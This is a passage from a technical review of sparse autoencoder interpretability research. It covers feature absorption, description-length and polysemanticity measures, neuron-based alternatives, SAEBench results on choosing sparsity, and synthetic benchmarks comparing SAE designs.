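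The method protects general latents only from latents that come later in the order. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that latents within one nested dictionary can still be redundant or combine several concepts, and that different training runs may learn different latents. Matryoshka SAEs also failed the *Sanity Checks* test described earlier, as did other designs. Still, the method enforces sparsity in the usual way, so its success against absorption suggests that sparsity does less harm when the loss also rewards general latents.

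### Counting bits instead of latents

Absorption is one of several ways an SAE can merge features to use fewer active latents. Bussmann and colleagues describe another, where an SAE learns a latent for "red triangle" instead of one for "red" and one for "triangle". Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, blame this merging on counting only active latents. A code with one active latent out of a billion has an L0 of 1, but specifying which latent is active takes a lot of information.

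They imagine describing a set of activations to someone by sending a code for each activation, along with the decoder that turns the codes back into approximate activations. For each active latent, the code has to give its value and its position in the dictionary. With $B$ bits per value and $m$ latents, the description length of one code is at most about

$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

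Under the minimal description length (MDL) principle, the best SAE is the one with the shortest description at a given accuracy. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare a public SAE for GPT-2 with two extremes, using 7 bits per value. One is to send all 768 numbers in the activation. The other is a lookup table with an entry for every possible 128-token text from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

| Method | Calculation | Bits per token |
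|---|---|---|
| SAE with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| Lookup table | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the lookup table, which is 7 times 1,999, but its formula adds the two numbers. With the corrected figure of 2,006 bits, the lookup table's code is about 40% longer than the SAE's, rather than ten times as long. The table would also reproduce the activations exactly, while the SAE explains 93% of their variance.

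The comparison leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder, on the grounds that they become negligible over a large dataset. Leaving them out is reasonable for 25,000 latents but not for a lookup table. A table with one entry for each of ten billion training activations would need about 33 bits to identify an entry, so it would easily beat the SAE in this comparison. But each entry would take 5,376 bits to send, so sending the table and the codes would take more bits than sending the raw activations. The case against lookup tables therefore depends on counting the dictionary as well as the codes.

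Description length is more useful than L0 for deciding when a combination of concepts should have its own latent. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE can use one latent for each, or three latents that never fire together: one for $A$ alone, one for $B$ alone and one for both. Using three always lowers L0. If each latent is either on or off and is encoded separately, its average description length in bits is its entropy, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs on which it fires.

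| Inputs with both | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| 3% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Minimising L0 would add a combined latent for $A$ and $B$ even when they are independent, whereas minimising description length would add it only when they often occur together.

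The same calculation can still favor absorption. If "starts with S" is active on 25% of inputs and "short" on 5%, separate latents take 1.098 bits and the absorbed code takes 1.008. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a change to the decoder that would help. They arrange latents in a tree, where a specific latent can fire only if its general one does, so the sender describes the specific latent only when the general one is active. Separate latents then take $H(0.25) + 0.25\,H(0.2) \approx 0.992$ bits, the fewest of the three.

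They also require independent additivity, which means that people can understand each latent without reference to the others. A very compact code would be of little use if each latent's meaning depended on which others were active. Latents arranged in trees still meet this requirement, because a reader can understand each tree separately.

Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the sparse, wide ones learned latents resembling whole digits, and the dense, narrow ones learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could be part of several digits. The result is encouraging, but strokes are an obvious intermediate unit for digits, and language may have no equivalent.

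### Making blended concepts a separate cost

An absorbed dictionary looks better than a correct one on both axes of the sparsity-reconstruction curve, or at least no worse. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, add a third axis, which measures how far each latent's direction is from any single true concept. Their rate is L0 and their distortion is the mean squared error. For $m$ latents with directions $d_i$ and true concepts with directions $v_j$, polysemanticity is

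$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_j \cos^2(d_i, v_j)\Big)$$

A latent that matches one concept contributes 0 to the sum, and an equal blend of two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5. Here are the two dictionaries from the "short" example:

| Dictionary | Rate | Distortion | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged latent for "short" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

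The merged dictionary is simply better when measured on two axes, but the third axis shows what it gives up. This score covers only the dictionary directions, so it doesn't detect that the general latent fails to fire on "short". A version that also scores the encoder would detect this, because the encoder direction $g - s$ is itself a blend.

The central theorem concerns the lowest rate that any SAE can achieve within given limits on distortion and polysemanticity:

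$$R^*(D_0, P_0) = \inf\{R : D \le D_0,\; P \le P_0\}$$

Lowering the limit $P_0$ can never lower this rate or the lowest distortion at a given rate, because a stricter limit only removes SAEs from consideration. The proof requires no assumptions about the data, but the theorem doesn't establish that either quantity increases. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that for some data there is no increase.

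To calculate its size, they assume that concepts have perpendicular directions and equal strength, that the SAE has no offsets, and that every latent direction is a plain sum of some of the true ones. If no latent blends concepts, each active latent then removes exactly one unit of error, which gives

$$R + D = \text{true L0}$$

In the "short" example, a dictionary of pure concepts needs the true L0 of 0.30 to reach zero error, while the merged dictionary needs only 0.25. So even if L0 has a correct value, at which a correct dictionary can be perfectly accurate, a distorted dictionary may be just as accurate at a lower L0 and will then score better on the usual measures.

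Blending also depends on how often concepts occur together. Mencattini and colleagues analyze the case of three concepts and two latents, both of which may fire. Replacing a latent for concept $j$ with one for $i + j$ reduces the error exactly when $j$ occurs with $i$ more often than without it. This can happen even when the concepts are independent. If each is present on 60% of inputs, any dictionary of pure concepts has an error of 0.60, and one with a joint latent has an error of 0.48. If each is present on 10% of inputs, the pure dictionary has the lower error, at 0.10 against 0.18.

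The sharp threshold comes from assuming that latents are plain sums of concepts. When directions can tilt gradually, as in the previous section's two-feature example, even rare co-occurrence causes a little blending. Assuming no offsets also matters, since offsets probably explain why blends of negatively correlated features had the opposite sign in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments.

Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, using $k$ from 1 to 8 and a range of penalties on polysemanticity. Purer dictionaries had higher error at a given L0. The calculation assumed perpendicular concept directions, which is impossible for 20 concepts in six dimensions, so the trade-off also appears when that assumption fails. They conclude that making latents purer without increasing L0 or error requires different training data. Matryoshka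 SAEs are consistent with this, since their purer latents come with slightly larger error.

Nobody can calculate $P$ for a real language model, so Mencattini and colleagues use the theorem to check existing measures. They compare pairs of SAEs in which the first SAE's L0 and error are both no higher than the second's, and expect the first to be at least as polysemantic. For TopK SAEs on Gemma, automated interpretability scores contradicted this expectation in 89% of pairs and sparse probing scores in 35%. Random scores would contradict it in 50%.

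This is weak evidence against the automated scores, because the theorem applies to the purest SAE possible within each limit. Two trained SAEs may both be far less pure than that, and the one with lower L0 and lower error may have purer latents because its dictionary is better.

### Reading neurons directly

All of these proposals keep the learned dictionary and try to limit its distortions. The alternative is to use the neurons in a model's MLP layers. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its current value, so an MLP's output is already a weighted sum of directions with no reconstruction error. Neurons could replace a dictionary for this output if just a few mattered on each token and people could understand them.

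In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata helped find the early evidence of superposition in a vision model and now thinks that evidence was misread. With ordinary improvements to that model's architecture, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's values) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, but notes that this number depends on how one treats weak values and what counts as one job.

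A companion study from the interpretability company Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, called experts, and through one shared expert. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neuron values in the chosen experts and setting the rest to zero raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. This left 320 of 4,096 neurons per token in each layer, more than three times the L0 of 100 that Rajamanoharan and colleagues treated as the limit for a reasonably sparse SAE.

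Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. On tokens where a neuron fired strongly, values simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. Agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. These methods all worked best for strong values, which also had the most influence on the model.

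The sparsity result depends on what one counts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) notes that the 7.8% excludes the shared expert, whose neurons all stayed on. Including them raises the share to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers it to 12% for the same loss. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the loss within 2.9% of normal. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Anyone who reads neurons therefore still has to trade accuracy for fewer neurons per token, and the number needed grows with model size.

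In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined readability through what neurons add to the model. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fired for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated, but it added the token "John" in both cases.

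To read these contributions, they used the J-lens, which links directions inside a model to output tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that it averages the effects of small changes over many token positions, and that some positions add a lot of noise. The count could therefore miss concepts that the lens reads poorly. The result also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, since a reader can't tell from the "John" neuron firing which John the text is about.

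### What superposition would still require

The case for superposition is stronger in the residual stream than in MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress features in the residual stream, where saving space matters much more. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If this is right, MLP neurons can be readable while residual stream activations still need a dictionary.

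Clean neurons would be evidence against superposition *among neurons*, because superposition in a layer makes its neurons polysemantic, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. But a defender of superposition can object that interference should appear mainly as weak activity on unrelated inputs, which the neuron studies weight least. In Goodfire's test, removing this weak activity damaged predictions only modestly, which weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it.

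Direct evidence also suggests that learned latents still have an advantage over neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared SAE latents with the original neurons in two language models, scoring each unit on how differently it responds to different concepts. The SAE latents were less polysemantic and separated the concepts better. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods.

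Many of the SAEs discussed so far describe residual stream activations, which can't be described as briefly in terms of neurons. A researcher could write such an activation as the sum of everything earlier neurons added to it, but attention layers add to it too. inneratom-ai counts tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons that matter on one token across a whole model, while a typical SAE describes the activation at one layer with about a hundred latents and some error.

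## The view that the best sparsity depends on the use

Researchers use SAEs to detect concepts, to read what a model represents, to change its behaviour, and sometimes to replace the original activations. On the fourth view of the trade-off, each of these uses has its own best L0, and some values are clearly worse for a given use. If this is right, the best L0 should differ between tests of different uses, even on the same model, layer and width.

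### Eight tests on more than 200 dictionaries

The main evidence comes from SAEBench, for which Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs and ran eight tests on them. The SAEs covered seven designs: ReLU (the ordinary L1 design), Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, P-annealing and Matryoshka. The researchers trained each design at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Designs with a sparsity penalty could miss these targets, and the actual L0 values ranged from 20 to 1,000.

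The SAEs reconstructed the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. All trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences between them should come mostly from design, width and L0. The main results are for the widest SAEs on Gemma.

### Which L0 each test favours

Automated interpretability scores were often higher at low L0, while loss recovered improved as L0 rose. The interpretability benchmark tests each description on 14 passages, ten of which are random text, so a language model that always answered "none" would usually score about 71%.

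Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general concept, was lower at high L0. The benchmark measures absorption using the first letters of words. For each word, the researchers add up how much the main latents for its first letter contribute to that letter's direction, and how much other latents contribute. When the main latents contribute less than the activation contains along that direction, the score is the other latents' share of the total contribution, so it is 0.25 if the main latents contribute 3 and the others 1.

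With the benchmark's settings, any other latent that makes a positive contribution counts, however small the contribution. More active latents should mean more stray contributions and so a higher score at high L0. The benchmark's result was the opposite, so stray contributions can't explain it.

Dictionaries with an L0 above 400 did best on two tests of whether latents separate concepts. The first, RAVEL, checks whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, the researchers copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still associates it with the French language. The second, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), starts with a linear classifier for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. The researchers zero the latents most relevant to one class, then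 subtract the average drop in accuracy for the other classes from the drop for that class. If accuracy falls by 30 points for accountants and by an average of 2 points for the rest, the score is 0.28.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse codes force several concepts into one latent, which makes the concepts harder to separate. This fits the feature mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe. Reconstruction error may also lower the RAVEL scores of sparse SAEs. The test puts the edited reconstruction into the model without adding back what the SAE failed to reconstruct, so a sparse SAE may lose facts the edit was meant to preserve. TPP does add this error back, and the advantage of high L0 was even stronger there.

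Sparse probing and spurious correlation removal (SCR) sometimes did best at moderate L0. SCR starts with a classifier trained only on examples such as male professors and female nurses, which learns to rely partly on gender. The researchers zero the latents for gender and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

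where $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are its accuracies before and after the change, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the score is 0.5. SCR resembles TPP in zeroing a small set of latents, usually 20, so it is odd that only TPP favoured an L0 above 400.

| Test | L0 that tended to do best |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Low |
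| Sparse probing with one latent | Sometimes moderate |
| SCR | Sometimes moderate |
| Loss recovered | High |
| Absorption | High |
| RAVEL | High, above 400 |
| TPP | High, above 400 |

The sparse probing result is the weakest in the table because scores fell within a narrow range at every L0. The eighth test, unlearning, measures how well dangerous biological knowledge can be removed while preserving unrelated knowledge. It provides little evidence about sparsity, partly because Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge to be tested on only one of the available question sets.

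Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, repeated six of the tests with 90 of their own SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents, and L0 ranged from about 50 to 820. They also found the best automated interpretability scores at low L0, while loss recovered was close to its maximum across the whole L0 range. But they describe absorption as increasing with the number of active latents, especially on Qwen. Stray contributions could explain the increase. SAEBench's result fits the mechanism better, since an SAE with room for both the general and the specific latent gains less by merging them, but the conflict makes the effect of L0 on absorption less certain than the table suggests.

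### Readable latents and useful ones

Wang and colleagues also tested how well each SAE's latents could steer a model to bring out a concept in its writing. A language model rated each result for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The researchers then compared SAEs in pairs and asked whether the one with the higher interpretability score also steered better. At each L0, five designs on three models gave 15 SAEs and 105 pairs. Their rank correlations correspond to these counts:

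| Approximate L0 | Pairs that agreed | Pairs that disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81 | 24 |
| 80 | 71 | 34 |
| 160 | 62 | 43 |
| 320 | 62 | 43 |
| 520 | 41 | 64 |
| 820 | 50 | 55 |

Only the result at an L0 of 50 was clearly stronger than chance ($p = 0.003$). Many pairs compare SAEs from different language models, so some of the agreement may arise because one model is easier to interpret and to steer. Still, at high L0, a dictionary's interpretability score would be little help in choosing one for steering.

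These comparisons hold L0 fixed, so they don't show which L0 is best for steering. When the design was fixed and L0 varied, the more interpretable SAEs tended to steer better in four of the five designs, all but Gated SAEs. If that pattern isn't due to differences between models, the best L0 values for reading and steering may be fairly similar.

### Width and design also matter

In SAEBench, larger dictionaries generally scored better on loss recovered and automated interpretability. Absorption worsened with dictionary size for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries to protect general latents. SCR scores also fell with size for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs.

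Most designs still did worse on SCR at the larger width when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of zeroed latents from 5 to 500. They ran this test because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary, which could have explained the original result. They suspect that concepts split into narrower latents or that absorption increases. Training may also contribute, since the widest SAEs had 16 times as many latents as the narrowest but were trained on the same number of tokens.

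The researchers found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, which they tested at widths from 16,000 to 1 million. As width increased, loss recovered and interpretability improved, but absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. A wide dictionary may therefore be better for getting readable latents, and a narrower one for removing a concept with a few latents.

The best design depended on L0 too. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of these differences nearly disappeared, although P-annealing and ReLU still recovered less. Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight tests at L0 values of about 40 to 200 but often lost their advantage above that. ReLU SAEs recovered the least loss, yet at the largest width and an L0 above 200 they were the best at sparse probing with one latent. Karvonen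 and colleagues recommend testing new methods at several L0 values between 20 and 200.

The results may not carry over to other models. On Pythia-160M, reconstruction followed the same trends as on Gemma, but tests that use labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns. The researchers think the smaller model may represent concepts such as professions too weakly for these tests to work well.

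### A compromise of 50 to 150 and an estimate near 200

Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable balance for general use. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the best probing results at a higher L0, near 200, where the overlap between dictionary directions also changed sharply.

The choice of layer doesn't explain the difference. Both groups tested layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the correct L0 at about 200 to 250. The difference in width should have the opposite effect, since they expect narrower dictionaries to need a lower L0 and theirs had 32,768 latents, half as many as the SAEs in SAEBench's main results.

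Differences in SAE design could account for a small part of the gap. SAEBench includes Matryoshka SAEs, which did best at a fairly low L0, and the other study did not test them. But both studies include BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and the estimates for these two designs are all above 150.

The measures explain more of the difference, because the L0 range of 50 to 150 also has to account for automated interpretability, which favours low L0. The probing tests differ too, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 16 latents per probe on more than 100 tasks and SAEBench used mainly one latent on 35 tasks. With 16 latents, a probe can combine several partial detectors of a concept instead of relying on one latent to match it.

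SAEBench also tested too few L0 values to tell whether the best value is 150 or 200. Of its six targets, only 80 lies between 50 and 150, and the next two are 160 and 320. The peaks it found at moderate L0 for probing and SCR are therefore compatible with a best value near 200.

The compromise also depends on judgement. Karvonen and colleagues say that any score combining their tests would need arbitrary weights, and they give no weights for the range they recommend. Four of the seven tests in the table above favour high L0, so the lower end of the range makes sense mainly for people who care a lot about readability.

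A correct L0 could exist even though the tests disagree about which L0 is best. Loss recovered, for example, can keep improving after an SAE has enough latents for every feature, so a high L0 can score best on that test without giving more accurate features. Someone who needs accurate predictions may still have good reason to go above the correct L0, if there is one.

### How many latents preserve a model's predictions

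Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, study this last use. They call an SAE faithful if the language model still predicts text well when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, whether or not anyone can understand the latents. Their method uses the SAE to calculate a certificate, which is an upper bound on the original model's average loss.

They first run the SAE on a calibration text and record every latent that is ever among the $k$ largest. These latents form a pool. On new text, they then measure the loss of the model with a reconstruction from this pool, the average gap between the original model's loss and its loss with the SAE, and how often an input needs a latent outside the pool. The bound is

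$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta$$

Here $R(M)$ is the original model's loss, $R(h_G)$ is the loss with the pool's reconstruction, $\epsilon$ is the average gap and $\eta$ is the share of inputs that need a missing latent. The constant $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses, which is finite because the researchers mix every prediction with a uniform guess. They also add a margin because they tested only a limited amount of text. The certificate is informative if the total is below the loss of guessing every token with equal probability.

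For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B with $k = 64$, the three terms are about 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits. Their sum is 7.2 bits before the margin, compared with 17.0 for uniform guessing. Fewer active latents generally meant that the researchers needed more test sequences to get an informative certificate:

| $k$ | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,000 | 5,008 | 774,261 |
| 32 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 61,383 |
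| 64 | 2,000 | 3,008 | 5,008 |
| 128 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,008 |

The counts for Llama exaggerate the damage from low $k$. They come from a stricter certificate that has to hold for every pool of the same size, and a smaller $k$ usually leaves more latents out of the pool, which increases the number of possible pools and the margin. This could account for the whole increase at $k = 32$, but not at $k = 16$, where at most about 140,000 sequences would be needed if nothing else changed.

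The experiment also reduces the number of active latents in existing SAEs instead of training new ones at each $k$. The Llama SAE was trained with 192 active latents, so one trained with 16 might do much better at $k = 16$.

An informative certificate is a low standard. The bound includes the SAE's added loss twice, once in $R(h_G)$ and once in $\epsilon$. Llama's loss without the SAE is about 5.3 bits per token, so with unlimited test text and no missing latents, an SAE could add about 5.8 bits per token and still get an informative certificate. The SAE at layer 20 gets one with 450,000 sequences, although inserting it leaves the model's top prediction unchanged only 36% of the time.

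The accuracy of Llama on three multiple-choice benchmarks, all at $k = 64$, is easier to interpret:

| SAE inserted at | WinoGrande | PIQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | 70.5% | 80.4% | 63.4% |
| Layer 4 | 50.3% | 48.7% | 27.3% |
| Layer 16 | 56.1% | 59.7% | 40.3% |
| Layer 24 | 64.6% | 73.6% | 54.1% |
| Layer 30 | 61.9% | 76.2% | 58.2% |

Random guessing would score 50% on PIQA and WinoGrande and 25% on HellaSwag. At layer 30, the SAE removes about 14% of the model's advantage over guessing on PIQA and HellaSwag, but 42% on WinoGrande. The same number of latents can therefore be adequate for one task and poor for another. The layer matters even more, since 64 latents at layer 4 leave the model close to guessing on all three benchmarks. GPT-2 small lost at most one percentage point on any of them, but it was already close to guessing on WinoGrande.

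Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran these benchmarks only at $k = 64$, so the results don't reveal how many latents each task needs.

### When the choice matters less

Some uses are not very sensitive to L0. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses SAE latents to help generate varied training data. With 65,536 latents at layer 16, a larger $k$ reduced the reconstruction error but only mildly changed performance on the final task. Choosing layer 16 over layer 24 changed performance on toxicity detection by 3.46%. For this kind of work, a researcher might gain more by comparing layers than by tuning $k$.

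Another option is a single dictionary for several L0 values, like the one Gao and colleagues trained. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) presents one method, HierarchicalTopK. A single SAE trained for up to 128 active latents reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at 32, 64 and 128. This reduces the training needed to serve different uses, but good reconstruction at every L0 doesn't guarantee that the latents are equally good for each use. The range also stops at 128, far below the values above 400 that did best on RAVEL and TPP.

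## Does better reconstruction mean truer features?

On the free-choice view, the better SAE design is the one with lower reconstruction error at equal L0. This ranking helps in finding the model's own features only if lower error comes with latents that match those features more closely. In the earlier toy case, the true dictionary reconstructed worse than a blended one, but that result depended on L0 being too low. Larger experiments show a similar conflict between low error and true features across a wide range of L0 values, and there are signs of it in a real language model.

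### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to combine several known difficulties for SAEs. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the average feature has an overlap of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. The researchers estimate that a billion features in Gemma-2-2b would produce a similar overlap.

Most features are rare, with base frequencies ranging from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can occur only if its parent does, and only one child of each parent can occur at a time. Weaker random correlations link features across the whole set. Inputs contain 34 features on average.

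The researchers trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs on these data, with L0 values from 15 to 45 and five runs per setting. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features in the data, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

Two scores measure how well a dictionary recovers the features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. If latent $i$ has direction $d_i$ and its partner has direction $f_{\pi(i)}$, both of length 1, then for $m$ latents

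$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |d_i \cdot f_{\pi(i)}|$$

A perfect dictionary scores 1, and random directions would score about 0.15.

The other score, F1, concerns when latents fire. Suppose a feature is present on 100 inputs and its latent fires on 120, of which 90 contain the feature. The latent's precision is 90/120 = 0.75, its recall is 90/100 = 0.9, and its F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.9}{0.75 + 0.9} \approx 0.82$$

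The benchmark averages this over all latents.

### The best reconstructions came with poor features

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite reconstructing poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, explained the most variance at equal L0 but were among the worst on both recovery scores. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were close to each other and fell in between.

This pattern held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the feature frequencies and the depth of the trees. Stronger correlations increased the variance explained by most designs and slightly lowered F1, as expected if SAEs reduce reconstruction error by blending features that occur together.

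Changing L0 did not solve the problem. Raising it increased recall, because latents fired on more of the inputs that contained their features, but lowered precision, because they also fired on more inputs that didn't. The highest F1 for any SAE was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka SAE. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels to detect each of the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974.

A probe of this kind compares one weighted sum with a threshold, and the same kind of test determines whether a JumpReLU latent fires. A one-step encoder could therefore have detected these features almost perfectly, but training on reconstruction and sparsity didn't find the right weights.

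Chanin later closed most of this gap by having Anthropic's Claude run experiments on the benchmark for about two days, as described in *Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin suspects some of the gain is specific to this synthetic model, and early tests on language models gave mixed results.

In another experiment in the same post, Chanin gave a decoder the true feature values, which ruled out encoder mistakes, and trained its 4,096 directions to reconstruct the activations. MCC still reached only about 0.87. This remaining error comes from the objective, because with too few latents for all the features, minimising squared error pulls the directions away from the true ones even when the latents fire correctly.

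### Why a one-step encoder falls short

An SAE's reconstruction error depends on its encoder as well as its dictionary. Even with a perfect dictionary, a one-step encoder may fail to find the best code. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that such an encoder must fail when inputs can contain two or more features and there are more features than dimensions. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap because the encoder learns one rule for all inputs instead of solving for the best code for each.

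A single linear step followed by a ReLU cannot always recover the correct code, even for three features in a plane. Suppose their directions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are 120 degrees apart, and at most two features are present at once, with positive strengths. Every activation then has exactly one correct code. The first latent should have the value 1 for $f_1$, for $f_1 + f_2$ and for $f_1 + f_3$, so its encoder weights must give zero for both $f_2$ and $f_3$. Because those two directions span the plane, the weights must all be zero, and the latent has the same value whether or not $f_1$ is present.

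Solving for the code separately on each input avoids this limit. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, illustrate the difference with a million concepts, 100 of them active at a time. Up to constant factors, solving for the code takes about 920 dimensions, while recovering the concepts with a linear map takes about 20,000. Many language models have a few thousand dimensions, enough for the first method but not the second. An SAE's threshold makes it more capable than a linear map, so the 20,000 figure doesn't apply to it directly.

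An SAE's reconstruction error can fall without any change to its dictionary, and so without its features becoming truer. Bal froze the directions and the choice of active latents in two toy SAEs and re-optimised only the latents' values. The squared error fell by 91% for an L1 SAE and 65% for a TopK SAE.

### Matching Pursuit and the cost of a stronger encoder

Matching Pursuit SAEs are an attempt to close the encoder gap. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) adapted them from a classic algorithm that builds a code in steps. Each step finds the dictionary direction most similar to what remains of the activation, subtracts the part along that direction, and passes the rest to the next step.

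Suppose a dictionary contains $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $d_3 = (0, 1)$, and the activation is $2d_1 + 0.6d_3 = (2, 0.6)$. Its inner products with the three directions are 2, 1.96 and 0.6. An encoder that picked the two latents with the largest inner products at once would wrongly choose $d_1$ and $d_2$. Matching Pursuit picks $d_1$ first and subtracts its contribution, leaving $(0, 0.6)$. The inner products are now 0, 0.36 and 0.6, so it picks $d_3$ next and recovers the exact code. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a theoretical result that Matching Pursuit can find the right components even when directions overlap heavily, as long as the heavy overlaps stay within small groups.

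That result assumes the dictionary already contains the right directions. An SAE's dictionary is trained together with its encoder, and an encoder that is good at fitting whatever remains can fit it with the wrong directions.

SynthSAEBench gives good evidence that reconstruction can improve while the learned features become less accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept L0 at 25 and varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, which forced the features to overlap more. As the overlap grew, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance, but their MCC and F1 fell. The other designs explained less variance, as expected for a harder problem.

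A rough calculation suggests that the more directions there are relative to the number of dimensions, the more of an activation a greedy search can reconstruct from directions unrelated to the features present. Among 4,096 random directions in 1,536 dimensions, the one most similar to a given activation has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, so subtracting the component along that direction removes less than 1% of the activation's squared length. In 256 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.23, and one step removes about 5%.

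The same conflict appears in a real model. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) compared Matching Pursuit, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with about 32,000 latents and L0 values of 85 and 265. At each L0, Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction and Matryoshka the worst. But Matching Pursuit did worse than both on sparse probing across more than 140 datasets, using 1 or 16 latents per probe, and had much more feature absorption. Chanin trained only a few SAEs and doesn't consider the comparison rigorous.

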